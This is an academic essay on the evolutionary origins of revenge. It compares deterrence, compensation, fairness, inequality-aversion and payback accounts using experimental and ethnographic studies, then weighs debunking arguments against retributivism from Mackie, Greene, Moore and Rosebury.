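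The commitment and training arguments both require an avenger to disregard some of the downsides of taking revenge. This is compatible with the evidence that people take less revenge on useful friends, or on offenders who are unlikely to reoffend, because the conditions that set off a desire for revenge can differ from those that stop it. For example, a man might become angry only at deliberate thefts by people he doesn't depend on, but once angry, he might seek revenge even at the risk of a broken arm.

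The cues an avenger responds to matter because aggressors adapt to them. If he backed down whenever revenge became dangerous, thieves would carry weapons. Overlooking an accident weakens deterrence very little, because the person who caused it wasn't deciding whether to do it. Forgiving a thief who has returned the goods is also fairly safe, because the thief has gained nothing. Forgiving everyone who says sorry is riskier, because anyone can say it.

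An avenger also need not ignore his own losses entirely. In Friedman and Singh's model, he gets a satisfaction of v ln h from inflicting a harm of h, where v is his vengefulness, and he loses c for each unit of harm. His net satisfaction is greatest when h equals v/c, so he always loses a total of v. If c doubles, he does half as much harm. Revenge deters in the model only while v is greater than c, so an aggressor strong or well armed enough to raise c to v can still cheat him.

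Revenge and milder responses also depend on different cues. *Cost and Normativity in Punishment and Partner Rejection* (Szanton, Martin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that people's decisions to punish depend more on the outcome of an act, while decisions to stop dealing with someone depend more on his intentions. This would make sense if punishment serves to teach, since a careless neighbour can learn from it too, whereas his intentions are a better guide to whether he is worth keeping as a partner.

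## Other accounts of what revenge evolved to do

If the desire for revenge evolved to deter, it should be strongest where revenge deters best. The evidence fits this prediction imperfectly. People who set penalties ignore the chance of detection, and Crockett and colleagues found that some people pay to punish a stranger who will never know they were punished. The mechanism may be crude, or the conditions it evolved for may have changed, since anonymous dealings were once rare. It may also have evolved to do something other than deter.

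Even a crude mechanism for revenge can be beneficial, because one act that prevents many thefts can make up for others that prevent none. According to a comment published with the paper by McCullough and colleagues, when one kind of error is more harmful than another, selection should bias people towards the less harmful one. A deterrent function would therefore be compatible with excessive revenge in some environments and excessive forgiveness in others.

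Evidence that revenge evolved for something other than deterrence has to show a consistent pattern in how revenge departs from what deterrence would predict. For example, if people whose goats were stolen ignored the chance of detection but cared a great deal about getting the goats back, revenge might have more to do with recovering what was stolen than with discouraging thieves.

### Paying the victim back

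In many small societies, a wrongdoer has to pay the person he wronged. Wiessner and Pupu (2012) found that among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, compensation followed 98 percent of offences, including murder and rape. Deterrence alone doesn't explain why the victim receives the payment, because losing two pigs deters a thief equally well whoever gets them. Fitouchi and Singh (2023), in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, propose that such payments restore cooperation between the offender and the victim.

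In their example, one man steals another's pig. The victim now has reason to stop cooperating with the thief and to retaliate, which would give the thief reason to hit back. Both men and their relatives would do better to settle. The settlement has to make up for the pig and include something extra so that the victim can expect not to be robbed again. But if it is too harsh, the thief may prefer to fight.

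The extra payment matters because returning the pig only undoes the theft. Suppose victims catch half of all thieves, and a caught thief just gives back the pig, which is worth 1. Thieves still gain 0.5 per theft on average. They lose on average only if those who are caught must also hand over more than the value of a second pig.

This hypothesis is about institutions, such as fines and peace ceremonies, which people invent and pass on. Fitouchi and Singh accept that the individual's desire for revenge seems to have evolved to deter, and they describe these institutions as ways of appeasing that desire. They reject the theory that small societies punish mainly to enforce group norms. If that theory were right, people who had not been harmed should do much of the punishing, whereas they should mostly mediate if punishment serves to repair relationships.

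Fitouchi and Singh first tested this on the Kiowa, bison hunters of the American Great Plains. In 1935 an ethnographer had asked older Kiowa about wrongs committed before they were confined to a reservation in 1875. Fitouchi and Singh counted 97 transgressions in the resulting book and analysed 91, leaving out cases that were unclear, involved outsiders or ended in suicide. In 44 percent of cases, nobody punished the offender. Victims did so in 30 percent and their kin in 17 percent. Uninvolved people punished the offender in six cases and made credible threats in two more. Seven of those eight cases concerned dangers to the whole tribe, such as murder or the disruption of a bison hunt.

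Outsiders were much more likely to try to make peace. They tried in 34 cases, including 17 of the 23 that turned into fights. A religious specialist often brought a pipe to the angrier party, and anyone who smoked it swore to take no further revenge.

But Fitouchi and Singh also predicted that payments to victims would be more common than plain harm to offenders, and this prediction failed. Among the Kiowa, plain harm, which ranged from killing the offender to taking a mistreated wife back to her family, followed 42 offences. Payments followed 23, and ten offences led to both. The Kiowa often took revenge without restoring relations, even though they had a way to restore them.

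The Mentawai, who grow sago and raise pigs on islands off Sumatra, fit the hypothesis better. They deal with most wrongs through a payment called *tulou*, usually in pigs, trees or cooking pots, which people often describe as a replacement for the loss plus a penalty. Singh and Garfield (2022), in *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice*, gathered 444 cases and found no evidence that outsiders had directly punished anyone. Nearly a fifth of offenders paid nothing, and payments were less likely between relatives. Asked why a payment had been especially low or high, people spoke of kinship, friendship and reciprocity. *How justice works in a small-scale society* reports that nobody mentioned the concerns of third parties, with one possible exception.

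Fitouchi and Singh reanalysed 302 of these cases. In the 42 where they knew the value of what the victim had lost, bigger losses led to bigger payments, though the loss accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Victims also took low payments as a sign of the offender's attitude towards them. One man who demanded a large iron wok for a damaged rattan palm received a coconut tree worth a tenth as much, and concluded that the offender was not interested in friendship.

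Among the Nuer, cattle herders of South Sudan, a killer's kin traditionally owed the dead man's family forty head of cattle. The family often wanted to accept, but they had to hold out to protect their reputation. A mediator known as the leopard-skin chief therefore threatened them with curses, and sometimes fought a mock battle with them, until they could give in without losing face. Their reluctance makes sense if families who accepted too readily looked like easy victims. Deterrence therefore seems to have mattered alongside compensation, even when a killing was settled with cattle.

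The evidence has weaknesses. Some of the Kiowa were recalling events from decades earlier, the Nuer material contains no case counts, and three societies are a small sample. The evidence also describes what communities do about wrongs, which may differ from what victims want.

### Four experiments on compensation and deterrence

In *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026), Fitouchi and Singh extend the idea from institutions to individuals' feelings. They propose that retributive feelings serve to restore mutual benefit between partners, both by compensating the victim and by imposing a further penalty that deters the wrongdoer. They tested this in four experiments with 74 Mentawai adults and 600 Americans.

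Participants wanted victims to be compensated with the same kind of thing they had lost. They wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the wrongdoer had gained no more. They also endorsed penalties on top of restitution, with higher penalties for repeat offenders and intentional offences.

The preference for repayment in kind is the hardest result for a pure deterrence account to explain. A thief should fear losing a canoe as much as losing pigs of the same value, but a victim who has lost his canoe needs a replacement.

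The effect of the victim's suffering is less decisive, because McCullough and colleagues can explain it too. Deterring a thief who thinks only of profit requires an expected penalty greater than his gain, whatever the victim has lost. But on their theory, someone who does great damage for a small gain gives the victim's welfare very little weight, and needs a stronger lesson. A heavier punishment may also be justified because great damage is more worth preventing.

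Deterrence predicts the higher penalties for repeat and intentional offences, but people would also want them if they simply thought such offenders deserved more. Compensation and deterrence together account for the results better than either does alone.

The combination also makes people's indifference to detection less puzzling. If much of a penalty repairs a loss, only the rest has reason to grow when the offence is hard to detect. Compensation does not explain the secret fines in Zurich, however, because the victims received none of the money that the trustees lost.

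### Restoring fairness

Nicolas Baumard, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2010 that humans punish to restore fairness rather than to support cooperation in the group. In his view, a wrong upsets the balance of interests between offender and victim, and retributive intuitions serve to correct the imbalance. Fitouchi and Singh built their hypothesis partly on this idea, and both accounts explain why punishment should be proportionate and why payments to victims matter.

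Fairness in this sense means that people have what they are owed, not that everyone has the same amount, so a rich man robbed by a poor one has still been treated unfairly. This account predicts that victims will be satisfied once the balance is restored, even if the offender seems likely to offend again, whereas victims who wanted to deter him would ask for more.

*Compensate a little, but punish a lot* (2019) reports an experiment relevant to this prediction. Participants judged how far different amounts of punishment would restore justice after a selfish person had gained illegitimately. Only nearly complete punishments, on which the punisher spent $25 or $32, seemed to restore it fully. Participants also thought that the person would be about equally likely to repeat the behaviour after $5, $10 or $15 of punishment, and much less likely to after $25 or $32. The punishments that seemed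 to restore justice were therefore roughly the same ones that participants expected to deter the person.

This could reflect either deterrence or fairness. Fairness would require taking back the illegitimate gain, and the largest punishments did so by removing most or all of the selfish person's money. A clearer test would describe an offender who had given back everything but plainly intended to offend again.

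### Coming out behind

Natural selection favours those who do better than others, so a theft may harm its victim both by leaving him with less and by leaving a rival with more. According to the fitness-levelling hypothesis, punishment evolved to close the gap between victim and wrongdoer, and any deterrence is a by-product. If so, we would expect people to punish only when doing so harms the wrongdoer more than it harms them, to stop once the gap has closed, and to care little whether the wrongdoer created it on purpose.

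Dislike of inequality can make people destroy one another's money. Dawes and colleagues (2007) gave group members random incomes and found that people paid to reduce the incomes of the richest members, who had done nothing wrong. But when a victim of theft punishes a thief who is richer, either revenge or dislike of inequality could explain the punishment. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012) separated the two motives by varying how much money each player started with. Victims punished theft only when it left the thief richer than the victim.

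Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge*, repeated the test with more people and finer choices. They recruited 4,912 Americans online and paired them. One member of each pair could steal 20 cents from the other, who could then buy up to four units of punishment at 5 cents each. Each unit took 15 cents from the thief for some victims and 5 cents for others, who therefore could not narrow the gap between themselves and the thief by punishing. The table shows how many people punished.

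| | No theft | Theft that left the victim level or ahead | Theft that left the victim behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit took 15 cents | 4% | 19% | 34% |
| Each unit took 5 cents | 3% | 6% | 10% |

Some victims punished even when they still had at least as much money as the thief, or when punishment couldn't reduce the gap. Bone and Raihani attribute this to a desire for revenge. But falling behind made victims more likely to punish, at least when each unit of punishment took 15 cents from the thief. Victims who had fallen behind most often chose the exact amount that would make the two players equal, while the others most often chose the harshest punishment available, which put them further ahead.

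The fall from 34 to 10 percent is weaker evidence for a desire for equality than it seems, because victims who wanted revenge also had less reason to pay for punishment. When each unit of punishment took only 5 cents from its target, they got a third as much harm for the same money.

A desire to end up equal could also have evolved because it deters. Suppose two people each have 70 cents and one steals 20 from the other, leaving the victim with 50 and the thief with 90. At the better rate, the victim can pay 20 cents to remove 60 from the thief's total, so both end up with 30. The thief is then 40 cents worse off than if he had not stolen. Someone who always insisted on equality would be a bad person to rob, even if he never thought about future thefts. These experiments test what motivates people to punish, which does not settle why that motive evolved.

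### How common is each motive?

*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) estimated how many people act on each motive. Representative samples from Britain and the United States, totalling 2,010 people, played six games that included twelve decisions about punishment. In most of the games, another player could steal 20 pence from the participant, who could then pay 10 pence to take 30 from that player. The games differed in who ended up richer, whether a player or a computer decided on the theft, whether punishment took 30 pence or 10, and whether the victim was the participant or somebody else. Each motive predicted a particular pattern of choices.

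The most common pattern was never to punish, which 43 percent of participants followed exactly. Another 6 percent punished only when a theft left them poorer than the thief, and 7 percent punished whenever doing so made the players more equal. Fifty people, or 2.5 percent, followed one of the patterns that the researchers labelled deterrence, norm enforcement or revenge. About 41 percent fitted none of the patterns. In a statistical model that allowed for occasional slips, never punishing was again the most common pattern, followed by punishing whenever it made the players more equal.

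Claessens and colleagues conclude that levelling motives are more common than motives to change behaviour. The design favours that conclusion. To count as a deterrer, a participant had to punish in four games, including one where punishment was poor value, but a single punishment was enough to count as avoiding disadvantage. Participants were also poorer than another player only in a game where that player had deliberately stolen. People who punished only in that game may have disliked being behind, or they may have wanted revenge only when the thief came out ahead.

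The labels are also misleading about retribution. To fit the "revenge" pattern, people had to punish even when a computer had decided on the theft. Someone who wanted only deliberate thieves to suffer would have spared those players, and the researchers would have counted that person as a deterrer. But every game was anonymous and played once, so punishment could not deter anything. The study separates people who responded to harm from those who responded to unequal outcomes, but it does not separate retributive from deterrent motives.

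Earlier findings also differ on how much inequality matters. In 2021 Deutchman and colleagues, again including Raihani, published *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion*. With stakes of a few pence, small differences in experimental design may determine which motive appears stronger.

### Payback without records

The accounts so far mostly concern people who remember what others have done to them. Wiegman thinks that payback began much earlier, in animals that could not remember such things. In his first example, a male rat attacks strange males that enter its territory, trying to bite their backs, and the intruder soon turns to defence. A rat that has lost one fight is more likely to lose the next, even to a rival of its own size, so the resident has little more to fear from the intruder. Yet if the intruder cannot escape, the resident may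 keep attacking for almost an hour.

Wiegman argues that if the attacks evolved to deter, they should stop when the intruder gives in, because more fighting takes effort and achieves little. But in the wild a beaten rat can run away, so resident rats may seldom have needed a way to stop. The hour of fighting may only show what happens when a cage keeps the intruder from escaping.

Wiegman's alternative relies on the war of attrition, a model that the biologist John Maynard Smith published in 1974. Two animals fight over something worth 10 to each of them. The fight harms both animals more the longer it lasts, and the one that holds out longer wins. Each animal has a limit on the harm it will accept before giving up. No fixed limit is stable, because some other limit always does better against it. In the stable solution, each animal picks its limit at random, and the limits average 10. The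 fight ends at the lower of the two limits, which averages 5. Each animal wins half its fights, for an average gain of 5, but it also suffers an average harm of 5, so its average net gain is zero.

Both would do better to follow a convention. If whichever animal arrived first keeps the prize, neither fights, and each gets 10 in half its contests, an average of 5. But if owners gave way whenever a rival ignored the convention, that rival would win almost every contest. Owners therefore have to be ready to fight just as they would without one. A rival that outlasts them then loses 10 on average from fighting to win a prize worth 10, so it gains nothing by breaking the convention.

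In this model, rivals would take advantage of an owner that had to learn from experience whether fighting is worthwhile. Selection should therefore favour an unlearned urge to attack anyone who breaks the convention, whatever the immediate losses. Because of this urge, a rival loses, on average, about as much as it stood to gain, which Wiegman calls payback in its most primitive form.

Wiegman denies that this urge evolved to deter harm to the individual. He points out that the opposite convention, in which the newcomer takes the prize, would also be stable, and newcomers would then fight to enforce it. The function common to both cases is to enforce whichever convention exists, and he thinks this enforcement benefits the population. This step is harder to accept, because under either convention each animal that fights is defending its own claim, and a strategy is stable only because individuals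 can't do better by abandoning it. Fighting also makes it unprofitable to take what another animal claims, which is very close to deterrence.

Unlike the account of McCullough and colleagues, Wiegman's doesn't require the aggressor to learn anything or the avenger to know whether the harm was deliberate. Anything that frustrates an expectation can provoke the urge for revenge. This would explain why infants get angry when an expected reward fails to appear, and why Wiegman is inclined to count rage at a vending machine as a kind of payback. More elaborate revenge came later, when people could form more complex expectations about one another.

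Some evidence from other cultures fits the idea that revenge has a simple trigger. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, victims' families in many societies may demand compensation or take revenge without asking whether a death was accidental. But this also fits the view that revenge evolved to secure compensation, since an accidental death does as much damage as a deliberate one. Deterrence could explain it too, because people who have to answer for accidents are more careful and gain nothing by passing off a deliberate killing as an accident.

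Wiegman allows that selection may later have adapted this ancient urge to serve deterrence. His account therefore mainly answers Tinbergen's question about how a behaviour evolved, while the deterrence hypothesis answers the question about what advantage maintained it. The two accounts conflict over what first favoured payback, but both could be partly right about human revenge.

### General abilities and social norms

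Other critics doubt that a separate adaptation is needed to explain revenge. In a comment on the paper by McCullough and colleagues, Andrew Dellis and David Spurrett propose that one general system for reciprocity handles responses to both help and harm. Female baboons, for example, adjust grooming and aggression to each other's rank and behaviour, and have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of both. They say the case for a separate revenge system would be stronger if some people with brain damage could return favours but not injuries, or the reverse.

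Dellis and Spurrett also object that welfare tradeoff ratios do not determine how much revenge is enough. Someone with a hostile ratio of 1 to 10 would give up one dollar to make an enemy lose ten, but would also give up a million to make him lose ten million. Many ancient laws, however, set fixed penalties, such as one life for one life. Dellis and Spurrett consider the reply that people invented such laws to end feuds that a simpler urge had prolonged. If that were true, they suggest, related primates without laws should sometimes get into runaway cycles of retaliation.

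The anthropologist Stephen Beckerman stresses culture in another comment on the same paper. Drawing on the work of Raymond Verdier, he notes that people in many societies speak of revenge as a debt to be repaid. A killer's family may end a feud by giving a daughter in marriage to the victim's family, so that her children make up for the lost life. The rules also depend on social distance:

- Within a family or clan, violent revenge is forbidden, because it would only add to the group's loss. People usually leave punishment to supernatural forces.
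- Between groups that trade or intermarry, elaborate rules determine who may take revenge, on whom and how much. The aim is to balance the injuries and then resume peaceful relations.
- Against strangers and invaders there are no such rules, and the aim is to crush the enemy.

Beckerman argues that in the middle case, revenge is itself a way to settle a grievance and restore peace. This resembles Fitouchi and Singh's claim about compensation, except that a second injury replaces the payment. Zdybel (2025), in *Coexistence of Retribution and Compensation in Early Law*, describes a similar shift from revenge between distant groups to compensation between closer ones, but reports that retribution returns among close kin. That return is hard to reconcile with Verdier's rule against violence in the family, or with the Kiowa and Mentawai, who often let relatives off.

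McCullough and colleagues replied that critics risked confusing proximate and ultimate causes. The charge is fair against anyone who offers only norms as an alternative to deterrence, since norms, like upbringing, are a proximate explanation. Beckerman could reply that his claim about peace is about what revenge achieves, but he calls that its social purpose and does not say that natural selection favoured it.

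The charge does not rebut Dellis and Spurrett, who are also asking what selection produced. They think selection produced a broader ability and that revenge is one use of it. If they are right, deterrence might still be one reason the ability evolved, but revenge would have no design of its own.

### Telling the accounts apart

Much of the evidence does not distinguish between these accounts because they predict the same things. All of them can explain why people react more strongly to greater wrongs. Fitouchi and Singh admit that proportionate penalties also fit norm enforcement, because offenders may not accept punishments that seem excessive. Leniency towards relatives does not distinguish between the accounts either, because someone who depends on a relative has reason both to preserve the relationship and to forgo deterrence that would hurt their own interests.

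The accounts diverge more in unusual cases. Suppose someone loses a goat, and one detail of the story changes. The table shows what each account seems to predict the victim would want.

| | An uncle replaces the stolen goat | A storm leaves the thief poorer than the victim | The neighbour killed the goat by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Still wants revenge | Still wants revenge | Wants little or no revenge |
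| Restoring cooperation | Wants only the extra penalty | Wants repayment and the penalty | Wants repayment with little or no penalty |
| Relative position | Wants revenge only if the thief is still ahead | Wants no revenge | Wants to level the gap if now behind |
| Wiegman's payback | Still angry | Still angry | Angry, unless experience has taught him to expect accidents |

Most of the existing evidence concerns the last column. In the 2026 experiments, penalties were higher for intentional offences in both societies, which suggests that relative position is not the whole explanation. The storm would be a particularly useful test because the thief loses his advantage without learning anything about the victim.

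Fairness is missing from the table because it is hard to distinguish from restoring cooperation in these cases. The two should lead to different behavior when the offender is about to leave for good, because the victim can no longer save the partnership but the wrong is as unfair as before. The son who kills his father's dying murderer is in a similar position. He receives no compensation and preserves no relationship, and the murderer would have died by morning anyway. Only a wish to settle the balance, or an urge that no longer serves its function, would explain the killing.

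## Whether the evolutionary origin undermines the belief in deserved punishment

Someone who hears the story of the son at the bedside may feel that the murderer got what he deserved. Philosophers call this an intuition, a judgement people make without inferring it from anything else. Many defenders of retributivism treat such intuitions as evidence about what people deserve. If people have these intuitions only because retaliation used to deter aggressors, they may not be evidence of that.

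The son also took the law into his own hands, which is a separate reason to object to what he did. To set that objection aside, suppose a court has sentenced a murderer to solitary confinement in a cold cell, but he has a fever and will die tonight. The jailer can move him to the cell or leave him in a warm infirmary bed, and nobody else will ever know which the jailer chose. Moving him would make his last hours worse and, like the punishments after death that Smith discussed, would deter nobody.

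In *Retributivism*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie distinguishes three principles that often go by that name. Negative retributivism forbids punishing the innocent, or punishing the guilty more than they deserve. Permissive retributivism adds that we may punish the guilty. Positive retributivism holds that we ought to, because the wrong is itself a reason for the penalty. Many people who firmly accept the negative principle are unsure about the positive one, which is the only one of the three that gives a reason to punish. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a strong version of the positive principle in *Justifying Retributivism* (1993), arguing that desert alone justifies punishment, whatever other benefits punishment may bring.

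### The debunking argument

A debunking argument explains why people hold a belief in a way that removes their reason to trust it. Mackie made one about retribution in this paper and in its companion, *Morality and the Retributive Emotions* (1982). Joshua Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) contains another. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not it does any good, mainly because wrongdoing makes them angry.
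2. Humans feel this anger because ancestors who felt it and acted on it left more descendants.
3. The anger would have had this advantage whether or not wrongdoers really deserve to suffer.
4. So if wrongdoers do deserve to suffer, it is a coincidence that anger leads people to think so.
5. A feeling that could lead to the truth only by coincidence is not evidence.
6. Nothing else gives the belief enough support, so it is unsupported.

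Greene's evidence about anger includes a study by Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in which people read about companies that had injured someone, such as a worker who became anaemic after exposure to benzene. Across the cases, average outrage and average recommended punishment correlated almost perfectly (0.98). This doesn't show which came first, since people might be outraged because they already think the company deserves punishment. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Small and Loewenstein (2005), in which people could pay to fine someone who had been selfish in an investment game. They imposed almost twice the fine when they already knew the offender's number as when they had yet to draw it, and their anger and blame followed the same pattern, even though knowing the number has no bearing on what the offender deserves.

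Mackie explains how private resentment could become general. People who resent injuries on one another's behalf all benefit, so natural selection or cultural transmission can spread the habit. This shared resentment covers only some harms. People join in resenting theft but not commercial competition, even though competition can ruin a shopkeeper just as thoroughly.

Greene describes a friend called Alice to show why a coincidence is suspicious. Alice says that she chooses dates for their wit, charm and kindness, but she has liked everyone taller than six foot four and nobody shorter. We don't need to refute her remarks about wit to suspect that height explains her choices. Greene argues that philosophers have similarly produced elaborate theories of why wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that these theories happen to support what anger already inclines people to do. Immanuel Kant, the best-known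 defender of retribution, could have explained the match by supposing that God gave people feelings that agree with the moral law, but a modern retributivist needs another explanation.

The argument also requires that retributivism has no better support than the feeling. Mackie rejects all the usual justifications. Some people say that an offender repays a debt to society, but a man who owes $10 doesn't repay it by throwing $10 away, and a prisoner's suffering pays nobody. Others say that punishment removes an unfair advantage. Mackie replies that, on that principle, a businessman who broke the speed limit to win a $100,000 contract should be fined $100,000, while a $1 fine would be enough for someone who murdered a man to rob him of $1. He thinks Hegel's idea that punishment annuls the crime rests on a confusion between the past crime, which nothing can undo, and future crimes that punishment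 might prevent.

Mackie's survey is brief, and retributivists have other theories. Bennett's essay, also titled *Retributivism*, discusses recent ones that justify punishment as a way to denounce crimes and express moral emotions. Mackie had objected that denunciation works by making the public more hostile to the crime, which is a good effect of punishment but doesn't show that the criminal deserves it. The jailer's case is awkward for these theories, because a secret punishment denounces the crime to nobody except perhaps the prisoner.

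Mackie's target is wider than Greene's. As Moore points out, Mackie was arguing against moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Someone who agreed with him would stop believing in objective duties to relieve suffering as well as in objective desert, but could still resent murderers. Greene wants to discredit only deontology, which holds that some acts are right or wrong apart from their consequences, and to keep its main rival, consequentialism, which judges acts by their consequences alone.

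### Origins and evidence

Most rivals to the deterrence account of revenge would support the debunking argument equally well. Greene himself assumes that punitive emotions evolved to stabilise cooperation, including in large groups. On this account, as on most of the others, these emotions spread because of their effects and would have done so whether or not anyone deserved to suffer.

Evolution may explain why a man wants to hurt someone who robbed him. But retributivists also think that punishment should be proportionate, that judges should be impartial, and that people who couldn't control their actions should go free. These views seem to come from reflection, and people can reason their way to truths that were of no use to their ancestors, as they do in mathematics. Someone who thinks the evolutionary origin undermines the belief can answer that people have mostly used reflection to settle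 whom to punish and how much, and that it hasn't given them a reason why wrongdoers should suffer at all. This answer works only if retributivists can't repair the justifications that Mackie rejected.

Greene accepts that a belief produced by natural selection can still be true. He would not call it wrong to love adopted children or use birth control merely because doing so doesn't spread a person's genes. He claims that the feeling that wrongdoers deserve punishment is no reason to believe that they do, just as a stopped clock showing noon is no reason to believe that it is noon, even if it happens to be right.

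Many evolved judgements are reliable, however. If people evolved to fear snakes, the fear helped their ancestors only because some snakes are dangerous. The debunking argument therefore also needs the claim that anger at wrongdoers, unlike fear of snakes, would have been just as useful if the belief it encourages, that wrongdoers deserve punishment, were false. This is plausible for deterrence, because a beating can deter a thief whether or not he deserved it.

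Accepting the argument might not change how anyone feels. Levy's *The evolution of morality* compares morality with colour vision, which would be different if human eyes had evolved to detect ultraviolet light, as some insects' eyes do. Knowing this doesn't make the colours we see any less compelling. The jailer could likewise accept every premise and still feel that the prisoner belongs in the cold cell.

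### Pain, Pinocchio and a narrower argument

The same reasoning seems to undermine the belief that pain is bad. Animals that disliked pain avoided injury and left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not pain is objectively bad. Consequentialists need some belief about what is good or bad, because no one can follow the advice to produce the best consequences without knowing which consequences are good. Berker (2009), Kahane (2011) and Mason (2011) therefore object that arguments like Greene's would undermine consequentialism too.

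Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, tries to avoid this objection with a narrower argument against the principle that punishment has some value that doesn't come from its consequences. He calls this non-derivative value. Anger inclines people to act as if the principle were true. But if the evolutionary account is right, they have this inclination only because it had good consequences for their ancestors. Wiegman argues that a feeling with that history can't show that punishment has non-derivative value.

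He illustrates the point with a story about Geppetto, who is building a cyborg called Pinocchio. Pinocchio will look like a scrawny boy, and Geppetto foresees that other boys will bully him. Fighting back will hurt Pinocchio each time, but if he keeps doing it, bullies will eventually turn to easier victims. Geppetto can't rely on Pinocchio to foresee this, so he gives him an urge to resist bullies whether or not he expects to gain from it. Pinocchio comes to believe that resisting bullies is valuable in itself. If he learns why he has the urge, he should stop treating it as evidence for that belief, although he may still do well to act on it.

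Wiegman supports this with an account of what makes one thing a sign of another. The two must correlate because one causes or constitutes the other, or because they have a common cause. From 1999 to 2009, the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in correlated closely with the number of people who drowned in swimming pools, but the films are not evidence of drownings because the two have no such connection.

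Wiegman thinks that nothing connects retributive feelings with any non-derivative value in punishment. The feelings can't create the value, because they deter only when enough people have them, and a wrongdoer would presumably deserve punishment even where few people felt that way. If the feelings evolved for their effects, the value didn't produce them. And he sees no reason why whatever sets off the feelings should also make punishment valuable. *Doubts about Retribution* (Wiegman 2022) extends the argument to retributivists who claim that punishment is right in itself rather than good in itself.

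According to Wiegman, the argument doesn't apply to the belief that pain is bad, because that belief doesn't give actions any value apart from their outcomes. Survival may also be part of living well, whereas deterring thieves is not part of what makes a thief deserve punishment.

An evolutionary origin may not undermine the belief in deserved punishment any more than it undermines the belief that pain is bad. People think that pain is bad in itself, and not only when it warns of an injury. Pain felt in an amputated limb is as bad as any other. Yet people evolved to dislike pain because this helped them avoid injury. As with retribution, a feeling that evolved for its consequences supports a belief about value apart from consequences. A consequentialist could reply that anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad, while nobody experiences another person's desert in this way. That may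 be true, but this argument doesn't depend on evolution.

### Anger as a way to detect desert

Moore rejects the claim that any match between anger and desert would be a coincidence. He thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this fact helps cause people's retributive feelings, which are therefore evidence of it. *Moore's Moral Facts and the Gap in the Retributive Theory* (Rosebury, 2011) discusses one of Moore's examples, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A nobleman sets his dogs on an eight-year-old boy who accidentally hurt one of them, and they tear the boy apart in front of his mother. Ivan Karamazov asks his gentle brother Alyosha whether the nobleman should be shot, and Alyosha answers, "Shoot him!" Most readers probably agree. Moore thinks the best explanation of such a strong and common reaction is that the nobleman deserves it.

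Because lynch mobs also feel righteous anger, Moore trusts an emotion only if it is virtuous to feel and the judgements it supports are consistent with our other judgements. Turner (1996), in *The Light in the Darkness*, similarly accepts that the retributive urge evolved because it helped people survive, but still defends it as a sign of a virtuous character. Other retributivists appeal to guilt, arguing that decent people who have done wrong judge that they deserve punishment. Rodogno, in *Guilt, Anger, and Retribution*, denies that guilt typically involves this judgement.

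Consistency is a weak test. The legal philosopher David Dolinko imagined a man in about 1800 who defended the belief that women are inferior by saying it best explained his and his friends' intuitions about how to treat women. Moore replies that we sometimes see things wrongly too, yet eyesight still gives us good reasons for belief. But as Rosebury says, someone who hallucinates a car knows that a real car would have to be there for the experience to be accurate. It is much harder to say what a member of a lynch mob would have to find in the world to confirm that the hanging is proper.

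Moore also argues that explaining retributive judgments by upbringing does not rule out explaining them by desert. Physicists believe in protons partly because of their education, but also because protons cause what they see in cloud chambers. Evolution might likewise have given people a capacity for anger that real desert now triggers. The comparison works only if desert helps explain the anger. Physicists would see different things if there were no protons, but the debunkers think people would feel the same anger even if nobody deserved to suffer.

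Moore's best answer is that desert largely consists in culpable wrongdoing, which does make people angry. A smoke alarm detects smoke even if the landlord installed it only to lower his insurance premium. Anger could likewise be good at detecting deliberate wrongs, even if it evolved because the people who committed them were likely to do more harm. Culpable wrongdoing would then be the common cause that Wiegman could not find.

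But if desert is defined in this way, it still has to be shown that desert is a reason to punish. Rosebury points out that a man's responsibility for a crime is a fact about the past, and it doesn't follow that other people ought to make him suffer. Anger may be evidence that the prisoner committed a deliberate murder, but the jailer already knew that. He needs a reason to think that a deliberate murderer should spend his last night in a cold cell when it will do no good. Anger also varies with things that have nothing to do with culpability, such as how useful the offender is as a friend.

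Thoughtful people's intuitions differ more than Moore's example suggests. The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson believed in a moral sense, but he thought that on calm reflection we welcome suffering only when some greater happiness requires it. Rosebury shares Alyosha's reaction but wants the nobleman gone from the world more than he wants him to suffer. He adds that people may feel differently about an offender who is at their mercy in a courtroom or a cell. The dying prisoner is in that position, so Alyosha's outburst is a poor guide to how decent people would want the jailer to treat him.

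### What the jailer should do

If the debunking argument succeeds, a jailer's feeling that a prisoner deserves a cold cell is no reason to believe this, though the prisoner might still deserve it. People sometimes also conclude that retribution is wrong, or that society should keep it for its good effects. Each of these conclusions needs other premises, and the two may lead the jailer to act differently.

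Rosebury starts from the premise that causing suffering is bad unless something makes up for it. If that is true, moving the prisoner would be wrong, because the jailer would have a reason to leave him in bed and no good reason to move him. *How Much Certainty Do We Need to Punish*, which is partly a dialogue, suggests another premise that would make it wrong, that because so much is at stake in criminal law, we should be very sure an offender deserves his punishment before we impose it. *Humility, Not Doubt* objects that this treats moral claims like claims of fact. A DNA test can make a jury surer that a man committed a murder, but no similar test could make them surer that murderers deserve to suffer.

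Caruso, in *Morality is motivated by getting revenge*, agrees that an evolved urge to strike back sustains the belief in deserved punishment, but he bases his case against retribution on free will. In his view, nobody is the ultimate author of their actions, free from the luck of genes and upbringing. If he is right, wrongdoers don't deserve to suffer, whatever the origin of the urge to punish them.

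*Against Retribution*, a response to Moore, argues less convincingly that retribution can't be good in itself because morality has a forward-looking natural function. This moves from what selection favoured to what people ought to value. Greene avoids that step, since consequences that help spread genes need not be morally good.

Rosebury argues in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* that if we define justice in retributive terms, we should admit that a just punishment may be morally wrong. On this view, the jailer could be right that the prisoner deserves to suffer and still do wrong by moving him.

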